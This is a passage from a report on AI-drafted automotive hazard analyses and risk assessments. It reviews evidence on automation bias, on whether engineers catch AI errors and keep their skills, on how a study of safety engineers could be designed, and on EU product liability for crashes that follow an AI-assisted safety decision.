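| Writing up a safety case from supplied evidence | Similar to one human version, with soundness not tested | The wording, but not the argument |
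| Rating severity, exposure and controllability | Best ASIL macro-F1 of 0.261 | No |
| Deciding that a hazard needs no ASIL | 15 to 41 percent of ASIL A to C events wrongly dismissed | No |
| Deciding that a hazard list is complete | No good measurement for vehicles | No |

Because the answer for ratings is no, an engineer should rate each event before seeing the AI's rating. The AI's rating can still be useful afterwards, because a disagreement may reveal a fact that the engineer or the AI overlooked. The engineer should first review the events that the AI gave a higher ASIL than the engineer did, because underrating a hazard is usually more dangerous than overrating it.

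No study of vehicle hazard analysis has measured how often AI and engineers leave the same hazards off their lists. Radpour expects their errors to be largely unrelated and argues that benchmarks should measure the overlap.

A carmaker could fill some of these gaps with its own records. It could take finished HARAs, remove the ratings, and have a current model and engineers who had not worked on those projects rate the same events. This would give the human comparison that SAFARI lacks. The test would have to include many events that warrant an ASIL, because a sample dominated by QM events is a poor test for the most dangerous mistakes.

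## Whether engineers catch AI errors and keep their skills

An engineer's signature on an AI-drafted HARA means little unless a competent reviewer would notice what the AI got wrong or left out. Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which vehicle safety engineers review a draft with planted errors or missing hazards, to count how many they catch. In the audit that Bayerl and colleagues cite, rushed engineers missed every high-priority planted error, but we cannot tell from this audit whether they would have done better without AI. Reviewers in the study by Raeisdanaei and colleagues accepted irrelevant scenarios, which is another bad sign, but the researchers were scoring the AI and did not count what the reviewers missed.

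Better evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have deliberately given professionals wrong advice, and from software, where engineers review each other's work much as safety engineers do. Neither is a perfect match, because neither involves listing hazards.

### Errors of commission and omission

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines, for clinical work, two kinds of error that people make when they rely too much on an automated system. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. For example, an engineer might accept the AI's C1 rating even though the driver test they have includes only 20 runs. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the AI did not prompt them to, as when an engineer never considers towing because no row covers it.

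Both errors may have the same cause. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review in which Parasuraman and Manzey explained them by how people divide their attention. People with several tasks pay less attention to one that a machine appears to be doing well. If so, reminding engineers to be careful will probably help less than giving them fewer rows to check or more hours to check them.

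Errors of commission are easier to study, because the researcher can plant a wrong answer and see who accepts it. Most of the trials described here did that, so they provide much less evidence about hazards the AI leaves out. Omissions may be worse. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to check independently. An engineer can check an ASIL against the table in seconds, but has no comparable way to check that a hazard list is complete.

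### How professionals respond to wrong advice

In a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the recommendations unchanged, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average scores of 84.9 percent with the unchanged advice and 73.3 percent with the flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14 points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

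The 14-point loss is an average over all six cases. If it came entirely from the three altered cases, it averaged about 28 points in those cases. However, the trial had no group without AI. Some physicians may have scored lower because they lacked a correct AI answer rather than because the wrong one misled them, so the harm compared with working alone was probably smaller.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. Over 736 decisions, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers after seeing the AI's and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

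Whether they changed their minds for the better depended heavily on how the sources looked to them:

| Situation | A source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, physician wrong: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| AI wrong, physician right: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

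Trusting the AI's answer when a source supported it was sensible, since the AI was right on 93 percent of those questions and 66 percent of the others. This strategy failed when a source appeared to support a wrong answer. The counts behind these percentages are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the sources at random, so the questions with misleading sources may have been harder.

The same thing could easily happen in a HARA. A draft might rate controllability as C1 and cite a real study of how drivers react to sudden braking, but the study may not show that 99 percent of drivers cope, as C1 requires. An engineer has to look for that number in the study, which takes much longer than seeing that the title is relevant.

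The worst results come from a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into standard categories with the help of suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Experience of the radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
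|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists' task resembles rating severity, exposure and controllability, because both require choosing a category on a fixed scale by judgement. The experiment used simulated suggestions with a high error rate, so the percentages do not transfer to safety engineers. It is still worrying that the most experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong.

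By contrast, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which AI made pathologists more accurate overall, and accuracy fell after AI assistance in only 0.6 percent of observations. The two results are compatible, because harm depends on how often the AI is wrong as well as on how often people follow it. If reviewers accept half of all wrong suggestions, they leave two errors in a 400-row draft with 1 percent of rows wrong, and 60 errors if 30 percent are wrong. A low rate of harm with an accurate tool therefore does not show that its users are good at catching errors. If a company moves them to a less familiar kind of vehicle function, where the tool is weaker, they may leave many more errors uncorrected.

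### What software and chip engineers do

Code review is closer to a safety engineer's work, since both involve searching a long technical document for possible problems. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarises a controlled study in which expert developers reviewed code with an AI-written review to help them. They found more low-severity issues but not more high-severity ones, and they were neither faster nor more confident. The AI review had drawn their attention to the parts of the code it commented on.

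This result applies most directly to tools that comment on an engineer's work, such as NIT's late check for gaps. If safety engineers respond the same way, a team could fix the wording of dozens of rows and still not notice that towing is missing. The same paper mentions an industrial study of 4,335 proposed code changes. Developers acted on many of the automated comments but complained of faulty and irrelevant ones, and the changes took longer on average to complete.

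Labelling AI text is a simple measure that might make reviewers more careful. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested a label with 32 practitioners from 20 software organisations. People had written all of the code, but certain parts were labelled as AI-generated for some participants and left unlabelled for others. Eye tracking showed that reviewers looked at labelled code for longer, by up to 60 percent for the more complex parts. The length of their eye movements, which indicates how closely someone reads, did not change.

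Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the code to make the task realistic but did not score how many the reviewers found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped. Of the 32 reviewers, 14 used the prompt shown in the label to guide their review, and some treated it as a requirement to check the code against. That habit would be risky in hazard analysis, because a draft that ignores towing would still match a prompt that does not mention a tow bar.

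Interviews can show what engineers worry about, but they don't measure how many errors engineers miss. For *Controlling Context*, Moss, Watkins and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people at a large chip company, including engineers who used its AI tools heavily. Inaccurate output troubled them relatively little because chip design already involved strict checking. They had more difficulty controlling the context, which means getting a general-purpose tool to take account of their project, team and conventions.

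The first finding may not apply well to vehicle safety engineering. Chip engineers can verify a design with specialised software, but no software can confirm that a hazard list is complete. The interviewees could also report only the errors they had noticed. The difficulty with context does apply, since a tool without the information that the car can tow will leave out towing hazards, however good its reasoning is.

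For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in several industries, including an architect of driver-assistance systems. A development lead in airline crew planning described the "8 out of 10 correct" problem: most of the output is right, but the user cannot tell which part is wrong. At that rate, a 400-row HARA would contain 80 wrong rows, and the engineer would have to check all 400 to find them.

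*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a field experiment on how developers perceived and used two AI review tools at WirelessCar, a Swedish company that makes software for connected cars. Studies like this can help a company choose a tool its engineers will accept, but they cannot show whether those engineers catch the tool's errors.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

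One way to try to limit an AI's influence on people's answers is to make them commit to their own first. This reduced anchoring in *Who Goes First?*, but it did not improve overall accuracy in the trial by Everett and colleagues. Physicians in that trial took an average of 631 seconds per case when the AI went first and 688 seconds when they went first themselves. The second average rose to 723 seconds, about 15 percent more than with the AI first, after the researchers excluded participants who had not followed the instructions.

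Writing an answer before seeing the AI's would probably take much longer in hazard analysis than in medical diagnosis. A physician can write down three diagnoses in a few minutes, but a safety engineer may need days to produce a hazard list worth comparing with the AI's. The benefit could also be greater, because the list would contain hazards that the engineer might not think of after reading the AI's draft.

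People who answer a question before seeing the AI's answer can still abandon a correct answer afterward. Every physician in the study by Chanda and colleagues answered first, yet they gave up a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases in which a source seemed to support a wrong one. A company could therefore require engineers to record why they changed a rating after seeing the AI's, and have the independent reviewer check those changes first.

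### Explanations

An AI's explanation could help a reviewer find a mistake in its reasoning or make the mistake more convincing. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a brief diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

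The step-by-step argument raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working without AI (95 percent confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). Neither of the other formats produced a significant gain. When GPT-4's preferred diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the list of five diagnoses adopted it in 63 to 80 percent of cases, compared with roughly 25 to 31 percent for the other two formats.

Part of the advantage of the step-by-step format came from better answers. GPT-4 was right in 80 percent of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75 percent when it gave a brief diagnosis. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the AI's correctness was the same in every format, the step-by-step format no longer had a significant advantage, although it still had one in a regression that adjusted for correctness. Step-by-step reasoning can also make answers worse. In the SAFARI benchmark,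 asking models to reason first made them dismiss more real hazards, so a company has to test how the format affects the AI's draft as well as the reader.

Explanations also take time to read. The step-by-step arguments averaged 189 words and the brief outputs 63. For a HARA with 400 rows, full arguments would come to about 75,000 words, or more than five hours of reading at 240 words a minute. An engineer with four hours for the whole review could not finish reading them. It would be more practical to show a full argument only for ratings that decide an ASIL or that the engineer and the AI disagree on.

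*AI Consilium* (2026) cites a less encouraging randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the harm. Those explanations marked parts of an image, whereas the radiologists in the newer trial could follow an argument and disagree with a step. This may explain the different results, but nobody has directly compared the two kinds of explanation in hazard analysis.

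### Questions that make the reviewer stop and think

Some interfaces require users to answer a question before continuing. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested such questions with 214 people who used AI for writing tasks and had to decide whether the AI's plan and draft were good enough. One group identified the assumptions behind the plan. Another said how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

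Asking about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and did not increase mental effort. Combining the two questions was no better and may have been worse. However, participants thought the question about changing a step was more helpful, so a company that chose a question based on its engineers' preferences might pick the less effective one.

Writing tasks are very different from vehicle safety work, but the question about assumptions is promising because it can help engineers notice what the draft omits. An engineer who has to write down what the draft assumes about the car's load and attachments may well think of a trailer, which approving each row would not prompt them to do.

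The main drawback is irritation. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues, in which the designs that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones users found frustrating or cumbersome. An engineer who had to answer the same question 400 times would probably start answering without thinking. Asking it once for each vehicle function or group of driving situations would take little time and might keep engineers answering honestly.

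### Showing how uncertain the AI is

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to see ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations with or without accuracy warnings. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. The warnings gave ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark. For each case, they also gave an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light, both based on the average judgement of three AI models from different families.

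Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit could be large or barely noticeable. We cannot tell whether the general figure or the case ratings helped, because the physicians saw both together. This gain cannot be compared directly with the 14-point loss in the 2025 trial because the AI model and the comparison groups were different.

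A traffic light works much better for wrong ratings in a HARA than for missing hazards, because it can only mark rows that are already there. But language models tend to make the same errors, so a wrong rating may get a green light even when three models check it. An engineer who sees that green light may then check the row less carefully than if there were no light at all. A company should therefore measure how often green rows are wrong before it tells engineers to concentrate on the red ones.

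### Whether engineers lose their skills

An engineer who relies too much on AI drafts may still be able to work without them. Skill loss means that the engineer has become worse at unaided analysis after months or years of reviewing drafts. To test for it, researchers have to take the AI away and compare people's work with their own earlier results or with the work of colleagues who did not use AI. The experiments on over-reliance cannot test for skill loss because participants use the AI for only an hour or two, which is too short a time to lose a skill.

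The partners in AIOLIA's case study on safety engineers nevertheless feared that AI could turn professionals, particularly those with less experience, into "passive validators" of its decisions, and that companies would replace qualified staff with people who know too little to notice subtle errors. These fears are informed opinion about a tool at an early stage, and nobody measured either effect. Bayerl and colleagues acknowledge that skill loss is hard to quantify and may become visible only when a system fails or something unusual happens.

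The two fears need different responses. Regular unaided work might keep an experienced engineer in practice, but it would not stop a company from replacing that engineer with someone cheaper. The company's hazard analyses would then get worse even though no individual had lost any skill. Bosch and colleagues include the long-term capability of the workforce among eight things they think an organisation should examine when it adopts AI, which suggests that the concern extends beyond car safety.

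Evidence about learning is a little more direct. In the requirements study by Broccia and colleagues, students who started with ChatGPT improved less, although two short exercises cannot show the effects over a career. How learners receive help may also matter. Ghosh and colleagues describe research by Kazemitabaar and colleagues in which beginners had to explain their reasoning step by step before they received AI-generated code, which kept them engaged and prevented passive copying.

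Similar warnings about trainee doctors rest on weak evidence. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* reports warnings in viewpoint and survey-based papers that trainees may accept an AI's conclusions too early. These papers show that teachers are concerned, and teachers may be the first to notice a real problem, but the papers do not measure how much skill anyone has lost.

### Junior engineers

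People with less experience often gain the most from AI and are also the easiest to mislead. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* studied 185 medical students who had not yet started clinical training. AI improved their diagnoses overall, especially for students who had done badly without it. Accuracy rose for 65 students and fell for 26. Both groups reported more influence from the AI than the other students did, but they could not tell whether it had made their diagnoses better or worse.

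A manager therefore learns little by asking junior engineers whether a drafting tool helps them. The manager would learn more by comparing the ratings they give before and after seeing the AI's with those of a senior engineer who has seen neither the AI's ratings nor theirs.

Training seems to offer some protection against automation bias. In a simulation of breast-imaging decisions, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that the odds of this bias were only 0.09 times as high among residents with more training as among residents with less. For example, if half of the less-trained residents' decisions showed the bias, about 8 percent of the more-trained residents' decisions would. The true effect is probably smaller, because the study had only about 20 residents and experience protected the mammogram readers in the study by Dratsch and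 colleagues much less.

Giving AI drafts to junior engineers brings the largest immediate gain, but those engineers are the least able to reject a bad draft and have the most to learn from working without one. One compromise is to let them use AI drafts for most functions but have them analyse some functions alone first, then go through the differences from the AI draft with a senior engineer. This takes hours of both engineers' time, and no trial has shown that it preserves skill, but it would show what each junior engineer can do unaided.

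### An experiment with safety engineers

Researchers can remove known hazards from an AI draft and count how many of them reviewers find. To learn whether seeing the draft makes reviewers find fewer, they would also need a group of engineers who never see it. Such an experiment could use an emergency braking function from a finished project. Independent experts would first agree on a reference list of hazards and ratings, using the project's final hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), later incident reports and several AI drafts. The experts would then prepare an AI draft that is correct except for 12 missing hazards and 12 wrong ratings.

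At least half of the missing hazards should be ones that real AI drafts left out, because hazards that researchers choose to remove may be unusually easy to spot. The item definition must also contain enough information for engineers to identify each missing hazard. For example, if a hazard involves an optional tow bar that the definition does not mention, the experiment tests whether engineers can guess that the vehicle may have one.

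The researchers would randomly assign engineers to three groups, each with four hours in total:

| Group | First two hours | Last two hours |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Own analysis | Own analysis, continued |
| AI first | Review of the AI draft and search for missing hazards | The same, continued |
| Engineer first | Own analysis without seeing the draft | Comparison with the AI draft and a merged list |

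The groups need equal time, because otherwise one might do better just by working longer. Before the test, the two AI groups would review a few short, error-free drafts, so that they trust the tool about as much as they would at work. The researchers would tell everyone that drafts can contain mistakes, but not how many or where.

The main outcome would be the share of the 12 missing hazards in each engineer's final list. The AI draft contains none of them, so engineers in every group have to find them themselves. If the group without AI finds seven on average and the AI-first group finds three, reading the draft has weakened the search. If both groups average seven, the competence shadow is much less of a concern, at least for this task. The researchers should also count how many of the 12 events with planted errors end up with the right rating, which measures errors of commission.

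Studies should count false alarms separately. One engineer might find six missing hazards and add three invalid ones, while another finds eight and adds forty invalid ones. Experts who don't know which group an engineer was in should judge every added hazard and changed rating. They should accept valid hazards that aren't on the reference list, since that list may also be incomplete.

The AI-first group starts with all the hazards in the draft, so it could find fewer of the 12 hazards and still produce the most complete list. The study should report both results and the severity of each missed hazard.

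A standard formula gives a rough idea of how many engineers each group needs:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ / Δ)²

Here Δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, and σ, the standard deviation, measures how much individual engineers' results vary. The two numbers in brackets correspond to a 5 percent risk of a false positive and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. With only 12 hazards, luck alone produces a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points if engineers find half of them, and differences in ability might raise it to 20. Detecting a difference of 15 points then requires 28 engineers per group, or about 38 per group (114 in total) after correcting for comparing three pairs of groups.

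At half a day per engineer, the study would take 57 working days, plus the time to prepare the reference list and judge the results. Few carmakers could spare so many safety engineers, but several could run the study together. A fourth group of 38 could review the draft with a question about its assumptions, to test whether that remedy helps engineers notice missing hazards.

The same engineers could help show whether people keep their skills when they work with AI. Each engineer would need to do a short unaided task at the start as a baseline, because two of the three groups use AI in the first session. After that session, the researchers would randomly assign teams to work either AI first or engineer first for six months, then have everyone analyse a new function without AI. Half of the engineers should get function A in the first session and function B in the second, and the others the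 reverse, so that a harder function does not look like a loss of skill. If the AI-first teams fell behind the others, especially among junior engineers, companies would have evidence for protecting time for unaided work.

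## Who is legally liable when an AI-assisted safety decision causes harm

If an AI draft leaves out a hazard and an engineer approves it, the carmaker will usually have to pay for any resulting injuries. The injured person does not normally need to show that anyone was careless, or even that the company used AI. Convicting someone of a crime is much harder, because prosecutors generally have to prove what a particular person knew or should have done.

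In the trailer case, an engineer spent four hours reviewing an AI-drafted HARA that omitted towing. The car later braked hard for a shadow, and the caravan it was towing killed a motorcyclist. Suppose the carmaker first sold this car in Germany in January 2027.

The motorcyclist's family would probably claim first from the towing car's insurer, because German law makes a car's keeper liable for injuries on the road even if the keeper was not at fault. The insurer could then try to recover the money from the carmaker. Insurers can afford engineers and lawyers, so they may bring many of the claims that challenge how a carmaker used AI.

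### When the new EU rules apply

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a 1985 directive, gives EU countries until 9 December 2026 to adopt its product liability rules. Under both directives, a manufacturer is liable for damage caused by a defective product even if the manufacturer was not at fault.

The new rules cover products first placed on the EU market after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", but the old directive continued to apply only to products from before that date, so neither covered a car first sold on 9 December. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed this gap in May. The date normally applies to each car rather than to the model, so two identical cars can come under different rules. An older car may also come under the new rules if a later software update substantially modifies it, for example by adding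 emergency braking, because the EU treats a substantially modified product as a new one.

Many countries have been slow to pass the necessary laws. With less than four months to go, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), the 27 member states stood as follows:

| Progress | Countries |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
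| First steps taken | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

*Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Germany's parliament passed the new act on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October. In Austria, consultation on a draft closed on 12 November, but the government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December.

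If a country misses the deadline, a family can't normally enforce the directive directly against a private company. The court has to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as it can, and the family may be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay. The family could still use the older no-fault law, but they might lack the new rights to evidence, which matter most when the mistake happened inside a carmaker's office.

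### Whether the car was defective

A family suing the carmaker for product liability has to show a defect in the car rather than in its hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), because the quality of the analysis does not by itself determine whether the car is safe. Under the European Union's Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

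The court has to consider all the circumstances, and several of those the directive lists apply to the trailer case. One is reasonably foreseeable use, which surely includes towing for a car sold with a tow bar. Another is the foreseeable effect of products that people can be expected to use with the car, such as a caravan. A warning in the manual would not be enough to make an otherwise defective car safe.

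The carmaker could reply that emergency braking prevents far more injuries than it causes. That is relevant to what the public can expect, but it does not explain why the system brakes as hard with a caravan attached as without one. If the carmaker later releases an update that detects trailers, the update alone does not prove the earlier version was defective, so carmakers can fix a problem without automatically losing every earlier case.

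### What the family has to prove

By default, the person claiming compensation must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A family with no access to the carmaker's files would find this difficult, so the directive helps them in two ways.

The first is disclosure. Once the family has presented enough facts and evidence to make their claim plausible, the court can order the carmaker to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for instance by limiting who attends a hearing. The court can also require the carmaker to present technical evidence in an easily understood form, which may mean compiling a new document, such as a summary of the towing hazards the team considered.

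The second is a set of presumptions, which the court must apply unless the carmaker disproves them.

| What the family shows | What the court presumes | In the trailer case |
|---|---|---|
| The carmaker did not disclose relevant evidence as required | Defect | The carmaker refuses to hand over the HARA |
| The car broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect | ISO 26262 is a voluntary standard, so a breach of it is probably not enough |
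| An obvious malfunction caused the harm in foreseeable use | Defect | Hard braking for a shadow may count |
| The car was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | Causal link | A caravan swings out after needless hard braking |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | The family cannot work out why the camera software misread the shadow |

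The third row may surprise safety engineers, who do not count a misread shadow as a malfunction. A court does not have to follow their definition. The European Union gives the example of a glass bottle that explodes in normal use, and a lawyer could argue that a car braking hard on an empty road is malfunctioning just as obviously.

The last row is about AI in the car. A family can show that proof is too difficult without explaining how the camera's AI works. They do not have to explain the office drafting tool either, because their claim depends on how the car behaved.

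Countries may still differ on the last presumption. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording for the required difficulty, which could make the presumption easier to use. The directive does not expressly allow this change, so courts may have to decide whether it is valid.

### The carmaker's defences

A carmaker can avoid liability by proving one of several defences, but most would fail in the trailer case. The carmaker cannot argue that the defect arose later, because it was present from the first sale. Compliance with the law is a defence only if it caused the defect. EU law requires new cars to have emergency braking, but no law required the car to brake hard for a shadow.

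The most important defence for AI-assisted work is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not just what the company knew. A carmaker therefore cannot defend itself by showing that its AI tool did not list a hazard or that its engineers had never heard of it. For example, engineers have known for decades that braking can make a trailer unstable, so the defence would not cover that hazard.

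Better AI may make this defence harder to use. If another model available at the time lists the trailer hazard when an expert gives it the same item definition, the family has evidence that the carmaker could have discovered the hazard. The carmaker could answer that the expert already knew what to look for and ran the model until it listed the hazard. Someone would then have to show how often the model does so without a hint.

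The relevant period can also last for years, because it includes the time when the car is under the manufacturer's control. In European Union law, that control lasts for as long as the manufacturer can send the car software updates. A hazard that nobody could have found in 2027 might be easy to find with the tools of 2030, so a carmaker that still updates the car then would have good reason to repeat old hazard analyses with newer AI models.

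If the hazard was undiscoverable throughout, liability depends on the country. Germany keeps the defence for cars, so the carmaker would not have to pay under these rules. Finland excludes it, so the carmaker would have to pay even though nobody was at fault.

Even if the driver had made a mistake, such as overloading the caravan, the carmaker would still be liable to the motorcyclist's family for the full damage, although it might recover a share from the driver under national law. If the driver was also hurt, the court could reduce the driver's compensation because of the mistake.

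The supplier that built the brake controller might escape liability. Normally the maker of a defective component is liable alongside the carmaker, and the family can claim the whole amount from either. But a component maker has a defence if the defect comes from the design of the car or from the carmaker's instructions. A supplier that built the controller to specification could argue that the defect came from the carmaker's requirements, which left out towing because the HARA did.

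### How much the carmaker pays and for how long

The family can claim for funeral costs, lost income and damage to the motorcycle, unless the motorcyclist used it only for work. Depending on national law, they may also receive compensation for grief. Under these rules, the carmaker does not have to pay for the defective car, though the caravan's owner could claim for the caravan. Januschewsky notes that the old 500-euro deductible for property damage disappears. *Product liability extended*, a summary from the German chambers of commerce (DIHK), explains that caps on total liability disappear too.

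The family has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. Unless they have already sued, their right to compensation normally ends ten years after the car's first sale, which in this case is January 2037. A carmaker should therefore keep its safety records for more than ten years. AI suppliers often withdraw models much sooner, so it may be impossible to rerun the model that wrote the draft by the time of a trial.

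### AI logs and review records as evidence

German claimants have traditionally had limited access to a company's files, but Gleiss Lutz's *Product Liability / Product Compliance* advises manufacturers in Germany to prepare to provide internal documents in court. For an AI-assisted HARA, these could include the prompts, every version of the draft, the model's name and the time each engineer spent on it. According to Reed Smith, many EU countries do not give legal privilege to communications with in-house counsel, so messages to company lawyers may have to be disclosed too.

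The same record can help either side:

| Record | How the family could use it | How the carmaker could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Review times | An engineer approved 400 rows in four hours | The engineer had further protected hours to search for missing hazards |
| The engineer's own hazard list, saved before opening the draft | It listed towing, and someone removed it | It shows a real search that did not depend on the AI |
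| Repeated AI drafts | One of them listed the trailer hazard | A named engineer gave a sound technical reason for rejecting it |
| Tests with hazards removed from a draft | Reviewers found few of them, and the company changed nothing | Reviewers found most of them |
| Messages from the tool supplier | The carmaker ignored a warning about towing | The warning arrived only after the release |

A carmaker cannot defeat a no-fault claim by proving that it reviewed the decision carefully, so its review records help mainly in disputes where fault matters, such as a negligence claim, a criminal investigation or a claim against the tool supplier.

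Keeping fewer records would be risky for a company, even though a court can order it to disclose only evidence it has. Without records, the company would struggle to rebut a presumption or show that its supplier was at fault, and deleting files after a crash could lead to penalties under national law. A log that shows only quick approvals is damaging, but giving engineers more time is a better remedy than keeping fewer records.

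### Whether the engineer has to pay

The no-fault rules apply to businesses such as manufacturers, importers and distributors. A manufacturer can be an individual, but the definition is best read as covering people who run their own business, not an employee who reviews a document.

The family could still bring an ordinary negligence claim against the carmaker or the engineer, because the directive leaves such claims to national law. They would have to show that a careful person would have acted differently and that this would have prevented the crash. The second point can be hard to prove when the mistake is an omission. If the court's standard of proof is "more likely than not", the family would need to show that a proper search would probably have found the trailer hazard. If unaided engineers would find it only four times in ten, the claim might fail even though the review was clearly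 too short.

The family would have little reason to sue the engineer, who has far less money than the carmaker. The carmaker could try to recover its loss from the engineer, but German courts limit such claims. An employee usually pays nothing for slight negligence and part of the loss for ordinary negligence. Employees owe the full amount mainly when they acted with gross negligence or intent. An employer that allowed only four hours for the review would have a weak case.

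The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have made fault-based claims involving AI easier to prove, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the chain of companies that build and use AI. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that by late October 2026 lawmakers were split over bringing such rules back. New rules would make little difference to the family's claim against the carmaker, which does not depend on fault, but could matter more for a claim against the tool supplier.

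### Claims against the AI supplier

The drafting tool is software, which the European Union now counts as a product, even when people use it over the internet. The EU also treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. The family could therefore argue that the tool itself was a defective product and that its omission caused the death.

This claim would be hard to win. The tool is not a component of the car, because nobody integrated it into the car or connected the two. Its output was a list of hazards, and the directive does not treat information as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a claim by a newspaper reader who had followed a harmful health tip, because bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The claimant's lawyer could answer that the tool is software that failed to do its job, while a newspaper only prints an author's words. Courts have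 not settled the point, and few families would take the risk when a claim against the carmaker would be easier to win.

A carmaker that builds its own AI tool might count as the tool's manufacturer, because the directive's definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. Januschewsky thinks that a company does not become a manufacturer just by using AI internally, which is reasonable for a purchased chatbot. Counting as the tool's manufacturer would rarely matter to the carmaker, which is already liable for the car.

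ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault for injuries to people, but not for financial losses. It gives the example of the bank JPMorgan, whose clients bear the losses its agent causes. A carmaker that has paid a victim's family and recalled thousands of cars would probably also have to rely on its contract with the tool supplier to recover its own losses.

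In their contracts, software suppliers commonly tell customers to check the output, and they cap their own liability at the fees for a period such as one year. If the tool costs 60,000 euros a year and the crash and recall cost the carmaker 42 million, the carmaker would recover about 0.14 percent of its loss under a one-year cap. The cap binds only the two companies, because under the directive no contract can reduce what an injured person can claim. A court may also set the cap aside under national law if the supplier deliberately hid test results showing that its tool missed trailers.

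A carmaker can negotiate these terms more easily before it buys the tool. Reed Smith advises companies to review how their supplier contracts handle compensation and access to the information they would need to defend against a claim. For a drafting tool, access to test results and old model versions may be more useful than a higher limit on compensation, because the carmaker cannot prove the supplier's fault without them.

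### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets duties for companies that supply or use AI. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which must, among other things, allow effective human oversight. The act treats vehicles separately, and an AI assistant used in vehicle safety engineering generally falls outside the high-risk rules.

AI in the car, such as the network that recognises pedestrians for emergency braking, comes under type approval, the EU system in which an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. The AI Act lists the type-approval laws in Section B of Annex I, and most of its high-risk duties do not apply directly to AI in vehicles covered by those laws. Instead, the act amended the laws so that the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new technical rules for vehicles.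 The duty of human oversight would therefore apply to the braking system's AI only through future vehicle rules.

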